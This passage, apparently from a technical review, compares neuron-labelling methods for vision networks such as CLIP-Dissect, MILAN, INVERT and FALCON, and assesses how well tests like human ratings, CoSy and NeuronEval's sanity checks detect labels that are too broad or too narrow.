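Bai and colleagues compared a later method of their own with competitors including CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and Network Dissection. They report that human raters chose its descriptions as the best explanation more than twice as often as those of the best competing method. These raters, too, judged descriptions against highly activating images, so the study doesn't show which method better predicts a unit's behaviour on other images.

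### Predicting what the network does

The class-prediction experiment described earlier tested labels without raters. Oikarinen and Weng guessed an image's class by choosing the class name closest in meaning to one hidden unit's label. CLIP-Dissect's labels gave the right class for 10.28% of images, compared with 3.36% for Network Dissection's and 2.31% for MILAN's. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time.

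Even perfect labels would probably score low on this test. A unit for water may contribute most to a prediction of "sea lion", but "water" is a poor clue to the class name. The 10.28% is therefore useful for comparing methods, but we can infer little from it about how many labels are correct.

The network's weights provide weaker evidence. Each of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last hidden layer has a weight for each of the 1,000 classes, about two million in all. If the labels are informative, large positive weights should tend to connect units to classes whose names are similar to the units' labels. Oikarinen and Weng used the mpnet sentence encoder to measure the similarity between each unit's label and each class name, then correlated these similarities with the weights. The correlation was 0.120 over all weights and 0.258 over the 50,000 highest.

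These correlations are weak, but with so many weights they are far too large to be due to chance. Differences in weight account for only about 1.4% of the variation in similarity over all weights, and about 7% among the highest weights. Oikarinen and Weng present the result mainly as a discovery that strongly connected units in the network represent similar concepts. It also suggests that the labels contain some information, since random labels would not produce this pattern. It can't show how accurate the labels are, because correct labels might also correlate weakly with the weights.

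### Testing labels with generated pictures

*CoSy*, a 2024 benchmark, reports two scores. The AUC is the chance that a generated picture of the label activates the unit more than a control image does. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on the generated pictures minus its average on the control images, measured in standard deviations of the control activations.

The benchmark covers 50 random units from a late layer of each of six networks. It compares CLIP-Dissect with MILAN and with INVERT, which uses labelled images to choose the concept whose images the unit best separates from the rest. The table gives the average AUC, with the mean activation difference in brackets.

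| Network (training data) | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.93 (3.85) | 0.93 (3.23) | 0.61 (0.69) |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) | 0.44 (−0.08) |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.78 (1.29) | 0.89 (1.67) | 0.53 (0.12) |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.95 (4.59) | 0.73 (2.70) | 0.59 (0.37) |
| DenseNet-161 (Places365) | 0.82 (2.52) | 0.85 (2.21) | 0.56 (0.44) |
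| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) | 0.65 (1.11) |

To check the benchmark, its developers scored output units with their true class names and with random ones. The true names averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the network, and the random names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. CLIP-Dissect's labels for hidden units therefore score much better than random names, but usually somewhat worse than correct class names do for output units.

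CLIP-Dissect and INVERT do about equally well overall. INVERT has a slightly higher AUC on several networks, but this may be because it chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect has the larger mean activation difference on five of the six networks. Matching INVERT is a good result for CLIP-Dissect because it needs no labelled images.

A label with an AUC of 0.95 can still be imprecise, because on average 5% of the control images activate the unit more than a picture of the label does. In ImageNet's validation set, 5% would be 2,500 images, while SoftWPMI chooses the label from only the 100 images that activate the unit most.

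MILAN's scores are close to chance, partly because of labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". Such prompts are too vague for an image generator to use well, so the test may score some correct labels too low.

*CoSy* also scored labels for 50 units from each of the four blocks of ResNet-18 and from its output layer. Scores were generally lower in the earlier blocks for every method, more clearly in the mean activation difference than in the AUC. In the examples from the second block, the units responded to simple patterns but the labels usually named something more complex, so they deserve low scores. However, a correct label for a simple pattern might also score low if the image generator draws the pattern badly.

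FALCON's near-chance scores in this comparison come from the run with its selection thresholds set to zero. That change doesn't seem to fully explain the low scores, because FALCON also scored lower than CLIP-Dissect on the units that pass its original settings, though only 27 units pass.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues presented NeuronEval, a framework for comparing tests of label accuracy, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. It reduces almost every published test to two lists with one entry per image. One list gives how active the unit is, and the other gives whether the label's concept is present. The concept list can come from human raters, annotated data, a model such as SigLIP or the prompts given to an image generator. Each test then uses some measure of how well the two lists agree.

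Their example is a unit that responds to pets. The probing set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of the activating images that show the concept, and precision is the share of the images showing the concept that activate the unit. Papers that treat the unit as a detector for the concept swap the names, as in the simulations of rare concepts described earlier. Intersection over union (IoU) here counts whole images instead of pixels.

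| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all three. Asking people whether a label fits a unit's top images essentially measures recall, so the human ratings of CLIP-Dissect also can't distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad.

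Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks. The missing labels test removes half the marks, as described earlier, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test marks additional images at random until twice as many are marked, to imitate a label that is too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases.

Many measures fail when the concept is rare. Suppose a unit is active on exactly 50 of 50,000 images, and all 50 show its concept. The two tests give this unit the following scores.

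| Measure | Correct concept | Half the images removed | Twice as many images marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| *CoSy*'s AUC | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.75 |

After the removal, 25 images that activate the unit are wrongly grouped with almost 50,000 that don't. Because they are such a small share of that group, the AUC hardly changes, although the label now covers only half of what the unit detects.

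### Only five of 18 measures pass

Oikarinen and colleagues applied both tests to simulated units like this one and to real units from vision and language networks. To pass, a measure had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. The middle columns of the table give the average share of real units for which it fell. The last column gives scores from the comparison described earlier, on units with known meanings, where 1 is a perfect score.

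| Measure | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added | Score on units with known meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| WPMI | 96% | 59% | 0.80 |
| *CoSy*'s AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
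| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

Of the 18 measures, only the first five in the table passed. F1 combines precision and recall into one number and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision changes as one lowers the threshold for counting a concept as present.

WPMI was borderline. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, adding wrong images lowered the WPMI score for every unit in the last hidden layer but for none of the output units. Oikarinen and colleagues think the settings are responsible, especially a small $\lambda$. This makes sense because, without the penalty that $\lambda$ controls, WPMI depends only on the top images, as recall does. They advise against using WPMI for evaluation because the right settings are hard to choose for units with unknown meanings.

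The sanity checks seem sound, since replacing their random changes with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet gave very similar results. They are weaker for hidden units, which have no known correct concept. The researchers used the concept with the highest IoU instead, which makes it easier for IoU and F1 to pass on those units. Passing is also only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, passes despite its problem with baseline activations.

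Both of *CoSy*'s scores fail the missing labels test, though NeuronEval's version of the mean activation difference leaves out the division by the standard deviation. This insensitivity is useful with generated pictures. Some control images will show the label's concept without being marked for it, and a measure that reacted strongly to missing labels would lower the score of a correct label because of them. The insensitivity also means that a high *CoSy* score can't rule out a label that is too narrow.

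For CLIP-Dissect, the human ratings are weak at detecting labels that are too broad, while *CoSy* is weak at detecting labels that are too narrow. Good results on both would be much stronger evidence than good results on either alone, but only if both tested the same labels, and the two studies sampled different units. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining recall from human raters with precision from generated pictures into an F1 score.

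It matters which measures are combined. Another combination, the average of recall and *CoSy*'s AUC, was tested on vision transformer units with known meanings. It scored 0.89 with human annotations but only 0.008 when SigLIP estimated which concepts were present.

CLIP-Dissect's labels look less accurate under a measure that passes. In the simulation test described earlier, its labels for ResNet-50's last hidden layer had an average correlation of only 0.187 with the units' activations, although *CoSy* gives the same layer an AUC of 0.95. Both results can be true because pictures of the labelled concept usually activate the unit more than ordinary images do, while the label explains very little of how the unit's activation varies across those ordinary images.

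Human studies rarely use correlation because it requires people to judge many images that don't activate the unit, most of which don't show the concept either. Recall takes much less work to measure because it needs only the top images.

### The similarity score as a measure of interpretability

Oikarinen and Weng used the 500 human-rated units to choose a SoftWPMI cutoff of 0.16, above which they call a unit interpretable. It is the lowest cutoff that gives the labels above it an average rating of at least 0.75. Labels at or below the cutoff had an average rating of 0.53.

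In the two networks, 69.7% and 77.8% of units pass the cutoff, and Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the other 20% to 30% have no simple explanation. The ratings don't support such a sharp division, because a score of 0.53 is equivalent to rating every unit slightly better than "maybe". Many units below the cutoff must have labels that fit their top images reasonably well, and others may fall below it only because the candidate list lacks the right word.

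The cutoff is still useful for deciding which labels to check first, but it has the same weakness as the ratings, so a score above 0.16 doesn't show that a label is specific enough. The average of 0.75 is also partly a product of the method, because Oikarinen and Weng chose the cutoff and calculated the average on the same units.

More recent work tries to improve the CLIP-Dissect score. Kulkarni and colleagues deleted the sparse autoencoder features that did worst on this score and on steering combined, then added new units trained to match CLIP's predictions. For the autoencoder trained on LLaVA's image encoder, the average score rose from 0.154 to 0.244.

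| Group of features | CLIP-Dissect score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained features | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Final set | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The retained features alone average 0.238, so more than 90% of the increase came from deleting low-scoring features. The retained features didn't become clearer, since their weights stayed fixed. A separate measure, based on the similarity between images that activate the same feature, rose much less, from 0.517 to 0.556.

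The added units have the highest CLIP-Dissect scores, but this is weak evidence that their labels are accurate, because Kulkarni and colleagues trained these units on one CLIP model's predictions and CLIP-Dissect also relies on CLIP. They used a larger CLIP model for the evaluation, which reduces the risk of rewarding errors specific to the first model but not errors that both models share.
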